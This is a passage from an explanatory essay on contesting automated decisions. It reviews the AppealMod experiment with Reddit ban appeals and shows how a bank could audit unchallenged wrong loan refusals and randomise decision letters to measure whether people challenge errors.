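One option is to make appealing take more effort. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a Reddit community of over 29 million users, where volunteer moderators can ban people who break the rules. Over four months, 880 banned users appealed. Half followed the usual process and messaged the moderators. A bot sent the others a form asking them to describe their behaviour, explain how they might act differently, state the rule behind the ban and choose which of five sample comments the community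 should allow. Moderators saw these users' appeals only if they completed the form, which typically took about five minutes.

| | Usual process | Form first |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Bans that moderators lifted | 48 | 42 |

The form spared the moderators 70% of the appeals, including 52 of the 57 that contained abusive language. Moderators lifted 42 bans with the form and 48 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Users whose first message resembled past successful appeals were also more likely to finish the form. Their odds of completing it were 40% higher when their predicted chance of success was ten percentage points higher. This suggests that the form mostly put off people who would have lost anyway.

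But the experiment was too small to rule out a serious loss. The success rate fell from 11.0% to 9.5%, and the margin of error on that difference runs from a drop of 5.5 points to a gain of 2.5. The form might therefore have reduced successful appeals by as much as half. It may also have been harder for people whose first language isn't English, but the researchers couldn't check this because they collected no information about users' backgrounds.

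Moderators also often lift a ban because the user seems sorry and understands the rules, not because the ban was a mistake, so the predicted chance of success partly measures how well people apologise. The form suits apologies because it asks how the user would behave differently next time. A user who had done nothing wrong would struggle to answer that, just as Aisha would struggle with a form asking how she plans to manage her money better.

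The plainer letter requires a different kind of effort, because people have to name the figure that is wrong. Aisha can do that in a few words, and the reviewer then knows where to look. Someone who is merely disappointed has to find a mistake or invent one. This should screen out hopeless appeals while burdening legitimate ones less, although nobody has tested it. The bank would still need to accept appeals from people who can't point to a wrong figure, such as those who object to the limit itself.

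*Beyond Explanation* argues that people who want to contest a decision need access to evidence, somewhere to take the dispute, clear standards and an effective remedy, as well as an explanation. A bank that improved only its decision letters would send more people with good cases to a review office that might not be able to help them.

### Counting the errors that nobody challenged

The bank still has to find out whether its letters deter people from challenging wrong refusals. Suppose it refuses 10,000 applicants, 1,800 of them appeal, and reviewers reverse 600 of those refusals. To estimate H, the share of wrong refusals that people challenge, the bank also needs to know how many of the 8,200 unchallenged refusals were wrong. Reviewing all of them would be expensive, so it reviews a random sample of 400 after the appeal deadline.

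If 68 of the 400 turn out to be wrong, that is 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 21%. Applied to all 8,200, it comes to some 1,394 errors that nobody challenged. Then

H = 600 / (600 + 1,394) ≈ 30%

with a range of about 26% to 36% from the sampling error. If each check takes an hour, the audit is about ten weeks' work for one person.

The result depends on how well the auditors check the refusals. An auditor who looked only at Aisha's file would count her refusal as correct, for the same reason the software did. The auditors need to get recent credit reports or call some applicants to ask whether the figures are correct. If they relied on the files and found only 34 of the 68 errors, they would put H at 46%, which would make the letters look much better than they are. They should also decide each case before reading the explanation, and check a sample of the 1,200 failed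 appeals. If 5% of those refusals were wrong, there were another 60 legitimate challenges, and H is closer to 32%.

Some people are too busy or too ill to appeal, whatever the letter says, so an H of 30% doesn't show that the letter accounts for the other 70%. To measure the letter's effect, the bank has to assign different letters at random. If it sent the persuasive letter to 10,000 refused applicants and the plainer one to another 10,000, each group would contain about the same number of wrong refusals, because the bank made its decisions before it chose the letters. Suppose reviewers reverse 400 refusals in the first group and 800 in the second, as in the first section's example. An audit of 400 unchallenged refusals in each group would put H at roughly 17% to 24% for the persuasive letter and 35% to 47% for the plainer one, so the bank could be confident that the difference was real.

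The bank could make a rough comparison without an audit. If both groups contain the same number of errors and reviewers are accurate, twice as many successful appeals means H is twice as high. A difference between 500 and 600 successful appeals would be unlikely to arise by chance. The bank couldn't use the total number of appeals, which was nearly the same for both letters in that example. It would still need the audit to learn how many errors remain, and to avoid being misled by a letter that helps people send better evidence. Reviewers would reverse more refusals after such a letter even if no more people appealed.

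The bank would need a third group to test whether either letter discourages challenges compared with no explanation. This group would get only the decision, or the shortest lawful notice where the law requires reasons.

Audits also correct errors whether or not people challenge them. The bank can approve the 68 applicants straight away, but they are fewer than 5% of the estimated 1,394, so finding out what went wrong in their cases matters more. If 40 of the 68 errors came from loans already repaid, about 820 of the unchallenged refusals probably have the same cause. The bank could order new credit reports for everyone whose refusal depended on an old loan record, and Aisha would get her mortgage even though she hadn't noticed the error.

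The participants in the holiday rental study agreed that people shouldn't be responsible for correcting an AI's mistakes about them, and a few wanted compensation for the time it takes to prove their innocence. Kolářová and Schmude support justifications, but they also hold institutions responsible for making sure that decisions are correct. They compare leaving this to the people affected with using cookie notices on websites, which give people a formal choice so often, and with so little help, that many stop paying attention and give up their rights.
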